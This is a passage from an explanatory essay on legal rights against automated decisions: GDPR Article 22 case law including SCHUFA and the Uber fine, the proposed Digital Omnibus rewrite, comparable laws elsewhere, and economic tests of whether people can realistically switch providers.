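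Someone who wants a human to reconsider a lawful automated decision must still ask. Article 22 therefore combines a prohibition with human review on request. How much each part protects people depends heavily on how broadly courts read the contract exception.

### Credit scores

SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision about OQ's loan. The CJEU rejected this argument, interpreting "decision" broadly to include calculating a probability about someone's ability to pay. An agency's score is therefore an automated decision if the organisation receiving it draws strongly on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 by leaving the last step to the lender, and OQ would not have received a full explanation from either firm.

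The other conditions were then fairly easy to meet, because software produced the score without human involvement and the lenders' reliance on it made its effect as significant as a refusal. The remaining question was whether an exception applied, so the CJEU returned the case to the German court to decide whether Germany's law on credit scoring was a valid authorisation. The German court already seriously doubted that it was.

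An agency that loses such an argument has to find another exception, and it normally has no contract with the people it scores. However, Article 22 refers to a contract between the data subject and "a data controller", not "the" controller, so the agency could argue that the lender's contract counts. It would still have to show that its score is necessary for that contract.

The score's legal status also depends on what the lender does with it. The same score could be a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below 600 and only an input at a bank that interviews them. The agency may not know how each lender uses its scores, so it has a reason to require in its contracts that lenders also consider other information. Such a clause helps applicants only if lenders follow it. A regulator should check refusal rates among people with low scores before accepting the clause as evidence that lenders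 consider other information.

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in CK's case on the explanation a person is owed once Article 22 applies. The credit assessment firm had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in terms she could understand. The court suggested that showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. Such an explanation could have exposed the contradiction between the score the firm sent CK and its actual profiling of her.

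A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the firm's interest against the applicant's. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied this guidance on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information. In such cases, the explanation mainly helps the applicant contest the decision, because she can point to a specific error that lowered her score, such as a wrong address or someone else's debt.

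### Uber and Ola

Credit cases have mostly been about who makes the decision. In ride-hailing cases there is little doubt about that, and the parties have argued over whether a human took part.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims that drivers had brought against Uber and its competitor Ola. Uber had deactivated some of the drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. It argued that Article 22 did not apply because its staff had examined these cases. The court held that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Expecting this proof from Uber matters for anyone bringing such a claim, since only the company has records of what its reviewers did. The court also required both companies to explain more about automated decisions affecting drivers' work and pay.

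A much larger case began in France in 2020, when the human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of a group of Uber drivers. The association added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. On 24 August 2026 CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) announced that the Dutch authority had fined Uber €824,990,000. The complaint also covered other matters, and the Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside Europe.

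The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that there were 171 complainants and that the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, at first temporarily and then permanently if the ratings stayed low.

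The Dutch authority found that each deactivation was a decision. It found that the decision was solely automated because, in CNIL's summary, there was a "complete absence of human intervention". It found the effect significant because a driver with a blocked account could not take rides or earn money through Uber. The authority concluded that Uber had violated the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them.

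The authority counted temporary deactivations as significant effects, so a controller can't assume that an effect is insignificant because it will later restore the account. The case gives little guidance on how much work a human reviewer must do, because the authority found no human involvement at all. That also made it an easier case than the one in Amsterdam.

Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Neither authority's announcement sets out Uber's defence, but Uber could argue that the contract exception applies. A platform might plausibly need to block an account within seconds if it suspects that someone is using it to defraud passengers. That argument is much weaker for low ratings, which build up over many rides and leave time for a person to look at the reasons. Even if the exception applied, Uber would have had to offer human intervention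 and a way to contest the decision.

### The proposed rewrite

The contract exception is also the most important part of a proposal to rewrite Article 22. The European Commission published the proposal on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The European Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, must both agree to it before it becomes law.

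The Council's drafts have changed several times, which explains why descriptions of them conflict. Governments received the first, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), in February 2026. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to have been dropped. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* stated more firmly that the proposal to weaken the article was "no longer present". But the revised draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), does amend Article 22. It also shows the Commission's wording for comparison.

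| Text | Opening rule | Contract exception |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 today | The person has a right not to be subject to the decision | Automation must be necessary, which the Working Party read strictly |
| Commission, November 2025 | A controller may automate the decision only if an exception applies | Available even if a human could take the decision |
| Council draft, May 2026 | The person has a right not to be subject to the decision | The preamble still accepts automation where a human could decide |

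The change to the opening rule is smaller than it looks, because "may automate only if" still forbids automation in every other case. It would also rule out the old argument that people have to object first. But the rule would no longer start from a right of the individual to which the controller needs an exception. Courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they might interpret the conditions of a permission less strictly.

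The change to the contract exception would matter more in practice. The hypothetical lender would no longer have to explain why 23 employees could not do the work. It would still need to show that the decision was necessary for the loan agreement, but that should be easy because every lender has to decide whom to lend to. The recital in the May draft adds that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one, but it does not require the controller to compare them with a human decision-maker.

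Applicants would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. But a lender with a reliable contract exception would have no reason to ask for consent, so applicants would lose the only part of Article 22 that gives them something like a choice in advance. The Commission argues that the change would provide legal certainty, which is a real benefit because businesses have automated credit decisions for years without knowing whether a court would accept them as necessary. A clearer rule could explicitly recognise such decisions as necessary and focus more on the quality of review, though neither the Commission's wording nor the May draft specifies what the reviewer must do.

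The European data protection authorities had already endorsed the Working Party's stricter guidelines in 2018. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the package. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they objected to another of its proposals, a change to the definition of personal data that the Supervisor warned "would significantly narrow the concept". This matters for Article 22 too, because the GDPR covers only personal data. A firm could score records that it cannot itself link to a named person and argue that the regulation does not apply to it, even though its customer can make the link.

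Another proposal affects access requests, which people use to find out about automated decisions. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse or charge for requests made for purposes other than data protection. The May draft instead requires the organisation to show abusive intent. This is a considerable improvement for workers, who often request their data to prepare a claim about pay or dismissal. Uber drivers, for example, have relied on access requests. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concluded that the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data protection rights.

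Critics on the other side thought the Council was giving up too much of the reform. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that governments were cutting the legal text, expanding the recitals and leaving more to regulators whose strict interpretations had created the problem. For Article 22, this is a fair criticism of the drafting, because a recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it. If the statement about human alternatives appears only in a recital, a regulator has more room to keep applying the Working Party's interpretation of "necessary".

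Governments failed to agree in June. *Digital Omnibus* (AAVIT, 2026), published by an industry association that had campaigned for a delay, reports that Germany and seven other member states asked for more time. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ambassadors examined a further compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed the Council's negotiating mandate on 21 October. The mandate (document 14756/26, 179 pages) shows its changes to the Commission's proposal in bold and strikethrough.

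The May wording on Article 22 may have changed during these rounds. White's summary of the mandate covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but not Article 22. Anyone advising a client should check in the mandate itself whether the article still opens with the individual's right, and whether the contract exception contains the phrase "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". If it does contain that phrase, the governments have accepted the Commission's main change, however the article opens.

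Parliament had not adopted a position by 25 October, and negotiations cannot start until it does. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. A joint draft report by its civil liberties and industry committees, published on 25 June, may indicate what position it will take. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes the joint report as largely preserving the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed, but Parliament could still vote for something different. Until both institutions agree and the new law takes effect, controllers have to comply with Article 22 as it stands.

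### Decisions that Article 22 does not reach

Even on a strict reading, Article 22 does not give people a general right to human involvement from the outset. If the hypothetical lender has a valid contract exception, it can put all 10,000 applications through its system and provide human review only to applicants who ask for it. An applicant with an unusual history cannot insist that a loan officer read her file first. If the system rejects her, she can then ask for review, but by that time the flat she wanted to buy may have gone to someone else.

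Article 22 leaves a larger gap for machine-assisted decisions. If the lender hired enough staff to spend ten minutes on each file and gave them real authority to depart from the score, a court could well find their involvement meaningful, even if they departed from it in only 3% of cases. Article 22 would then not apply, and applicants would lose the rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision, as well as the specific right to an explanation of the logic. The lender would have no duty under the article to let a second person review the result, even though the software would still largely determine it.

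SCHUFA narrows this gap where one firm's score decides another firm's cases, but it may not help applicants against a lender that builds its own model and employs reasonably conscientious reviewers. The EU's AI Act adds some duties for such systems, but under Article 22 an applicant who suspects that the reviewers defer to the model has to prove, or persuade a regulator to establish, that they do so almost without thinking. The sharp boundary also gives controllers a reason to involve a person before the decision instead of after it. Applicants benefit if that person catches mistakes, but otherwise they just lose their right to complain.

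Article 22 also does not help people leave. It can get a driver's deactivation reconsidered, but it does not oblige another platform to accept her or recognise the ratings she earned at Uber. Her right to take her data elsewhere comes from Article 20, which covers data portability. The fine does not replace her lost income, for which she would have to claim compensation under another provision. The French drivers who complained in 2020 waited six years just for the regulator's decision.

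## Finding exit rights in other laws

People whom Article 22 doesn't help may still have an exit right under another law. A few laws let people refuse automated decisions, more let them ask for human review afterwards, and some provide only an explanation. The name of a right is a poor guide to what it provides. California's rules centre on an opt-out, but a business can usually offer an appeal instead, and Brazil gives people a right to review but doesn't require a human to do it.

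### Laws that let people refuse

California comes closest to an advance opt-out. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply when a business uses automated technology to make a "significant decision", meaning one that provides or denies lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. The agency's board adopted the rules in July 2025. The agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)* gives 1 January 2026 as their effective date, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

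The rules cover businesses with revenue above $26.6 million, according to the employment law firm Littler, and smaller businesses that process large volumes of personal data. They generally don't cover non-profits or government agencies, so they don't help people claiming welfare.

Before it collects the data or puts existing data to this new use, the business must explain what it will use the technology to decide, how to opt out, and how it would decide about someone who opted out. Consumer Reports (2025) had asked for that last explanation and welcomed it, but criticised the draft's "overall contraction in scope". With this notice, an applicant, unlike CK in Austria, learns in advance that the decision will be automated.

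If she opts out before the processing starts, the business must not run the system on her data. If she opts out later, it has up to 15 business days to stop. The rule does not require the business to reopen a decision it has already made, so an applicant who opts out after being rejected may remain rejected.

The most important exception lets a business withhold the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output and must consider whatever the applicant submits. The business therefore chooses whether people get an opt-out or an appeal, and most businesses will probably choose the appeal. If 5% of the hypothetical lender's 10,000 applicants opted out, its staff would have to decide 500 applications from the beginning. Appeals would exceed that number only if more than one in six of the 3,000 rejected applicants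 appealed.

This substitution is not obviously bad for applicants. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, job seekers valued an appeal slightly more than an opt-out. But, as under Article 22, an applicant with an unusual history cannot insist that a person read her file first.

Under two further exceptions, an employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal. The first covers automated screening of job applicants, provided that the employer uses the technology only to assess their ability to do the job, and that the technology "works for the business's purpose" and does not unlawfully discriminate. The second is similar and covers allocating work and setting pay. The rules set no maximum error rate, so an employer could argue that a screening system "works" even if it wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten. Neither exception covers promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal. An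 employer relying on an exception must identify it in the notice, so a regulator at least knows what to test.

A business can also avoid this part of the rules by involving a human in the decision. That person must know how to use the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the result. This test is more precise than the word "solely" in Article 22, but it also fails to cover decisions that a conscientious employee makes with a machine's help.

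China's right is broader as written. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on their rights and interests, and refuse a decision that an organisation makes solely by automated means. It lists no exceptions for contracts or consent, but it does not specify what the organisation must do after a refusal. If a lender can respond by closing the application, the right is of little use to someone who wants the loan.

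South Korean law is clearer about what an organisation must do after someone refuses an automated decision. Under Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, which took effect on 15 March 2024, people can refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. The organisation must then stop applying the decision or have a human reprocess it, unless it has a justifiable reason not to. But people cannot refuse if the decision is based on their consent, a legal provision or a contract with them. A Korean lender that obtains consent on its application form may therefore have to give a rejected applicant an explanation but not a new decision. In the EU, Article 22 allows automated decisions on similar grounds.

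### Laws that provide human review

The United Kingdom kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. EU law prohibits significant decisions made by machine alone unless an exception applies, while a UK controller may now make most of them without needing an exception, provided that it has the required safeguards in place. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change is not retroactive, so the old prohibition still governs earlier decisions. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, counts the change among the most material departures from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

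The safeguards in Article 22C closely resemble the European ones. The controller must inform the person about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the result. The main loss is the requirement that the automated decision be necessary, so a regulator can no longer object that a lender's staff could have decided the applications. That objection mattered most to people who never ask for review.

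The prohibition still applies to decisions based even partly on health, ethnicity or other especially sensitive data. For these, Article 22B requires either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contractual or legal basis. If a lender's language model reads an applicant's letter and takes into account that a missed payment happened during a hospital stay, the lender may have made a prohibited decision. The lender can avoid this by passing such letters to an employee with real authority.

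The British test is still whether a human was meaningfully involved, and anyone applying it must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations declaring that certain cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to settle disputes about rubber-stamping, but also to remove whole classes of decision from the safeguards. On 31 March 2026, the data protection regulator, the ICO, began consulting on new guidance.

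Colorado's test is different and covers many more decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a system's output "materially influenced" the decision. The output must have been more than a trivial factor and must have affected the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking the person. The act still covers such a decision if an employee considered it carefully and signed it. It applies to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and benefits.

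A person who suffers an adverse outcome must receive, within 30 days, a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. They can correct inaccurate data and ask for "meaningful human review", which the act defines unusually well. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, and understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. They must also consider the available relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. For Catherine Taylor, the Arkansas woman whom a background check wrongly flagged, primary evidence would presumably have meant the underlying court records, not the vendor's summary of them.

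The organisation must provide review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender could argue that 20 minutes of staff time costs too much on a small loan, which is the kind poorer applicants often need. The act also excludes content moderation and activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. An agency that suspends a benefit because software suspects fraud might rely on the fraud exclusion, although the claimant would need review more than most people. The right to correct data does not cover predictions or scores, so an applicant can remove somebody else's debt from her record but cannot demand a different score.

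Individuals cannot sue under the act. The state's attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 must normally give a business 60 days to correct a violation before starting proceedings, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* to the lack of private claims and to the number of industries the act exempts.

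The governor signed the act on 14 May 2026. It replaced a 2024 AI law that was due to take effect on 30 June. The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, which is also the attorney general's deadline for adopting detailed rules. The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed a draft on 11 August, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October.

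It is uncertain whether anyone will be able to enforce the duties from January. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the old law, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court barred its enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on an injunction that xAI planned to seek. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that violations during the pause would also escape penalties. According to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, xAI's deadline for seeking the injunction runs from the adoption of rules under the old law "or any legislation that may replace or amend" it. Under that wording, the pause could well carry over to the new act. Businesses should still prepare for January, because they may not be able to reconstruct records and explanations later.

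In some sectors, EU law also covers decisions that are not "solely" automated. Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The borrower can obtain a clear explanation, give her point of view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026 through national laws, so a lawyer has to check that the national provision exists and cite it.

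The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) gives stronger protection to people such as Uber's drivers, including those who are self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, even if the worker does not request it. Workers can also demand an explanation of any significant decision that an automated system made or supported, and ask the platform to review it. The platform has two weeks to reply. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, workers will generally find it difficult to rely on the directive directly against a private company.

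People who use a platform but don't work for it can rely on Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since 17 February 2024. If a platform removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms, the user has at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform cannot decide complaints solely by automated means. The creator whose account a platform has marked for demotion can therefore get a human review in the EU, at least if the platform cited a breach of its rules. Small platforms are exempt, and the right does not cover ordinary ranking by predicted interest.

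Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions about their credit or professional profile. A 2019 bill would have required a human to carry out the review, but the president vetoed that requirement. A company can therefore argue that running the case through a second system is enough. A second system might catch a data error, but it offers little to someone whose relevant facts neither system can take into account.

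### Laws that provide explanation or oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most systems for credit scoring, recruitment and deciding on public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong) and override their output. Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to assign this oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority. The organisation must also tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

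These duties make a human available but do not entitle a rejected applicant to speak to that person. An overseer could satisfy them by watching error rates across thousands of cases without reopening her case. Her only personal right is in Article 86, which lets someone seriously affected by a decision obtain an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions based on the system's output even if a human made the final choice, so it applies to some cases that Article 22 does not. But it gives her no way to have the decision changed, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide such an explanation.

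An amendment in June 2026 postponed the main duties for these systems, including Articles 14 and 26, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to have kept its original date. But the postponed chapter also contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so until December 2027 an organisation can argue that Article 86 does not yet apply to any system. An applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone during that period.

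### The laws compared

| Law | Who is covered | Trigger | What the person may demand | Main exception | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, automated decision rules | Residents dealing with larger businesses | Significant decision without human involvement | Opt-out or, if the business prefers, an appeal; explanation | Hiring, work allocation, and data under federal financial law | Duties from 1 January 2027 |
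| China, Article 24 | People whose data an organisation processes | Solely automated decision with major influence | Explanation; refusal | None listed | 1 November 2021 |
| South Korea, Article 37-2 | People whose data an organisation processes | Fully automated decision with significant effect | Refusal; explanation | No refusal where consent, law or contract applies | 15 March 2024 |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | People whose data a controller processes | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention, a chance to contest | Machine-assisted decisions | 5 February 2026 |
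| EU, Consumer Credit Directive | Consumers seeking credit | Credit assessment that involves automated processing | Explanation and review | Mortgages and most loans above €100,000 | 20 November 2026 |
| EU, Platform Work Directive | Platform workers, including the self-employed | Decision that a system takes or supports | Human decision on account closure; explanation and review | People who do not work through the platform | National laws due 2 December 2026 |
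| EU, Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Users of online platforms | Content or account restriction for illegality or breach of terms | Complaint that staff supervise | Small platforms | 17 February 2024 |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Consumers, employees and job applicants | Adverse decision that a system materially influenced | Explanation, correction, human review | Review only if commercially reasonable | Duties from 1 January 2027 |
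| Brazil, Article 20 | People whose data a controller processes | Solely automated decision affecting their interests | Review, not necessarily by a human | Trade secrets limit the explanation | September 2020 |
| EU, AI Act, Article 86 | People whom a decision seriously affects | Decision based on a listed high-risk system | Explanation | Other EU law already provides one | August 2026, but tied to rules postponed to December 2027 |

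### A rejected loan applicant in three places

Suppose one of the 600 creditworthy people the hypothetical lender rejects applied for a loan of €8,000, or the local equivalent, to buy a family car. Her credit file shows a default by someone else with the same name. The software rejects her application, and no employee looks at it.

In the EU, the decision was unlawful from the start if the lender had no exception under Article 22. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, the lender must also tell her that it used automated processing and that she can have a human assess her application. She can point out that the default is not hers and ask the lender to review its assessment and its refusal. The directive does not guarantee her the loan, but the lender would struggle to defend a review that ignored clear proof of mistaken identity.

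In the UK, the lender could use the system without showing that automation was necessary. It would still need an ordinary legal basis for processing her data, such as a legitimate interest. After a refusal, she would have much the same rights as in the EU, so an applicant who knows her rights and uses them would end up in nearly the same position under either law.

EU and UK law give different results when the lender adds an employee. Suppose the employee spends ten minutes on the applicant's file, has real authority to approve the loan, and accepts the score because the default looks genuine. That is probably meaningful human involvement, so the British safeguards no longer apply. Her rights under the Consumer Credit Directive remain, because the assessment still involved automated processing. The lender's 3,000 rejected applicants could therefore all ask for a review in the EU, but could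 not demand one under Article 22C in the UK. A British applicant can still have the default corrected under general data protection law, but the correction does not oblige the lender to decide again.

In California, a loan applicant may be unable to opt out of an automated decision or appeal it, even though the state's rules on such decisions expressly cover "the extension of credit or a loan". The agency made these rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which does not apply to personal information that a business collects subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The rules' definition of lending does not mention that federal law, which governs how financial institutions handle data about people who seek financial products for personal, family or household purposes. It protects applicants as well as borrowers, so the exemption still applies if the lender refuses the loan. The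 state act separately exempts many uses of credit reports that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates.

She therefore probably has neither an opt-out nor a human appeal, but federal law entitles her to reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must generally notify her of the refusal within 30 days of receiving her completed application, and either give the specific reasons or tell her how to get them. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any score it used. She can then dispute the default with the agency, which normally has 30 days to investigate. But even if the agency removes the default, the lender does not have to reopen her application, so she has to apply again, and the car may have been sold by then.

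The Gramm-Leach-Bliley exemption also produces an odd result for self-employed borrowers. It probably would not apply if a borrower wanted the same sum for a business delivery van instead of a personal car, because the loan would not be for personal, family or household purposes. She might then have an opt-out or an appeal under California's rules, provided that the lender was large enough and the credit-report exemption did not cover the data it used. The risk of error does not justify giving her more protection for the van than for the car.

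She would do better in Colorado, at least on paper. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that the state's act covers data sets that California exempts. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley exception in Colorado's general privacy law does not block the new right to correct data. She could have the default removed and then ask the same lender for human review, and ten minutes of an employee's involvement would not defeat her request. The lender can add the information Colorado requires to its federal refusal notice instead of sending a second letter.

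Her lender may still be exempt. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reported that the legislature had eliminated the old law's conditional exemptions for some federally regulated entities, but the official summary still describes exemptions for specified entities "to the extent the entities comply with other legal obligations". A lender claiming such an exemption should have to identify the obligation and show that it complied, because being in a regulated industry would not by itself meet that condition.

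Wherever she lives, she should also have the credit agency correct its file. A successful review would get her this loan, but the next lender to buy the agency's data would still see a default.

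## Testing whether people can leave

An applicant with a stranger's default on her credit file needs no statute to try another lender, though one that buys the same file may well refuse her too. A company that opposes a stronger exit right will naturally point to its competitors, so a drafter or regulator needs a way to check whether those competitors would do her any good. The check has three steps:

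1. List the outside options that the person knows about and could realistically get.
2. Price the move, including what she leaves behind and what she fails to earn in the meantime.
3. Find out whether the alternatives use the same model or the same data as the organisation she is leaving.

A welfare claimant fails the test at the first step, because no other agency pays the benefit. Borrowers, workers and platform users usually have a formal alternative, but they run into difficulties at later steps.

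### Listing the options

Counting competitors is not enough to test whether people can leave. In *Monopsony Makes it Big*, a survey of research on employers' power over pay, Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) point out that a firm can have power over its workers even when there are many other employers. A very large employer may have little power if its workers see other jobs as close substitutes.

Their model starts from a worker's consideration set, the jobs she knows about. She moves to a firm only if it is in that set and she prefers it both to the other jobs in the set and to not working. A tester can apply the same conditions. A rival platform counts as an option for a driver if she has heard of it, it operates in her city, and it is accepting new drivers with her kind of car. A lender counts for a borrower if it makes loans of the size she needs to people with her income. A lender that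 charges twice the interest is still an option, but the extra interest is part of the cost of switching.

The list should describe the person's position after the bad decision. A driver in good standing can compare two platforms at leisure, but if one deactivates her for suspected fraud, the other may ask about it.

### Pricing the move

Switching costs are what a person loses by moving, apart from any difference in the terms on offer. A driver who switches platforms loses her ratings, her trip history, and some income while the new platform checks her documents. A seller loses reviews and regular customers. Someone who leaves a social network loses touch with the people who stay.

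Suppose a driver would earn €100 more a month on a rival platform. Her reputation on her current platform is worth €1,500, the total earnings she would lose while rebuilding her ratings. She would need 15 months to recover that loss. If she also went two weeks without work and lost another €600, her total loss would be €2,100 and she would need 21 months, so a driver who expects to stop driving within a year would do better to stay. If she plans to drive for another 12 months, her platform can offer terms up to €175 a month worse than the rival's before she would gain by leaving.

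This assumes that she has to give up one platform to join the other. If she can use both, she can build a rating on the second while still earning money on the first, which makes switching considerably easier. A tester should therefore look for exclusivity clauses, and for bonuses that require a certain number of trips a week, since she could lose those bonuses by dividing her time.

The €1,500 also matters to a driver who never wanted to leave. If software wrongly deactivates her account, she loses her reputation and joins the rival as a beginner. The longer she has worked for the platform, the more the mistake costs her, which is a reason to give established drivers human review even in a city with several platforms.

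A rejected borrower loses much less by going elsewhere. She mainly faces delay and, in many countries, a record of each application that later lenders can see.

### How workers respond to pay

Economists call an employer's power over pay monopsony power. They usually measure it by an elasticity, which is the percentage of its workers a firm would lose if it cut pay by 1% and other firms changed nothing. With an elasticity of 2, a firm that cut pay by 10% would lose about 20% of its workers, while under perfect competition it would lose all of them.

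Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who do short tasks for small sums, respond little to differences in pay, even though they can switch between requesters (the people who post tasks) with a few clicks, which should bring the market close to perfect competition. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) found an elasticity of around 0.1, so a requester who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of the workers. The estimate comes both from a large collection of tasks posted on the site, using machine learning to isolate the effect of pay, and from five experiments that randomised pay. In the design that Caldwell and colleagues describe, workers who had finished a screening task could choose to tag more images for between 5 and 15 cents each, and higher offers attracted only slightly more of them.

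The workers were not necessarily trapped on the platform. The figure concerns one requester's tasks, and somebody who has already done the screening may carry on because looking for a better task would take more time than the extra cents are worth. But the figure does show that an exit can go largely unused even when it is very easy to use.

Uber drivers seem to be more responsive. In an experiment that Caldwell and colleagues summarise, drivers could work for a week at 10% to 50% higher earnings per trip. Those who could also drive for Lyft, Uber's main American competitor, responded significantly more strongly, which is good evidence that a real outside option changes behaviour. Even so, the estimates implied that Uber had sizeable power over its drivers.

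Gig work is not especially unusual in this respect. Caldwell and colleagues found a median elasticity of 1.9 and a mean of 3.0 across 73 studies of many kinds of job. Individual results range from 0.1 for nurses at US veterans' hospitals to about 17 at a large warehouse company, so it would be a mistake to assume lock-in without measuring it. One study found an elasticity of 1 to 2 in the short run and 4 to 6 in the long run, which suggests that a week-long experiment misses people who need months to arrange a move.

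All these studies concern pay, which workers can see. If the platform's fraud software starts flagging twice as many innocent drivers, a driver won't know, at least until it flags her. People probably leave even more slowly over worse decisions than over worse pay, so departures are also a poor warning sign for the platform.

### How far a platform can steer people

People who stay may still have to change what they do. A courier who needs to keep her account might work every Friday night because she believes the ranking system rewards it. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes measuring this kind of influence by a firm's performative power, the largest average change it could cause in its participants by choosing a different algorithm. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a traffic forecasting service, whose performative power is how much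 it could alter traffic patterns by changing the predictions it publishes.

An investigator first chooses a group of N participants, a set of algorithms that the firm could deploy, and a measure of distance between two records of a person's behaviour. Performative power is then

P = sup over f of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what participant u does now, z_f(u) is what she would do if the firm deployed algorithm f, E is an average over chance, and "sup", the supremum, is in effect the maximum. Suppose a delivery platform can choose only between two new ranking systems. The first would lead couriers to work one extra evening a week on average, and the second three. The platform's performative power over working hours is then three evenings a week.

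The investigator does not have to define the market or know prices, both of which are hard to determine for online platforms. Existing experiments can also supply a minimum figure. If a study has measured how much viewing changes when a site swaps the first and second items on the screen, the site can change viewing by at least roughly that much.

In the model that Hardt and colleagues use, a participant will put effort into pleasing the algorithm only up to her surplus, which is the value of being accepted minus the value of her best alternative. If acceptance is worth €100 a week to a courier and her best alternative is worth €70, she will put in up to €30 worth of effort. If the alternative improves to €95, she will put in no more than €5 worth. The model's upper limit on performative power falls in proportion.

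Competition has an even stronger effect in the model. When two firms offer perfectly interchangeable services, each firm's performative power drops to zero. But that result assumes participants lose nothing by moving to whichever firm treats them better, and it no longer holds if moving means giving up a reputation worth €1,500. Hardt and colleagues also find that firms that collude can together have as much power as a monopolist. Firms that buy the same vendor's ranking system might produce a similar result without any agreement, because a change by the vendor would alter the rules at all of them at once.

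A high figure doesn't prove lock-in, since viewers may follow recommendations because they like them. A high figure is stronger evidence when people would rather not make the change, as with the courier's Friday nights.

### When every alternative uses the same score

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers use the same or similar models. A person can then have many options, pay nothing to switch between them, and still be rejected by all of them.

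Suppose the hypothetical lender has four competitors, each of which also wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants. If the five lenders make mistakes independently, the chance that all of them reject the same creditworthy person is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. If they all use the same score and cut-off, the chance is one in ten.

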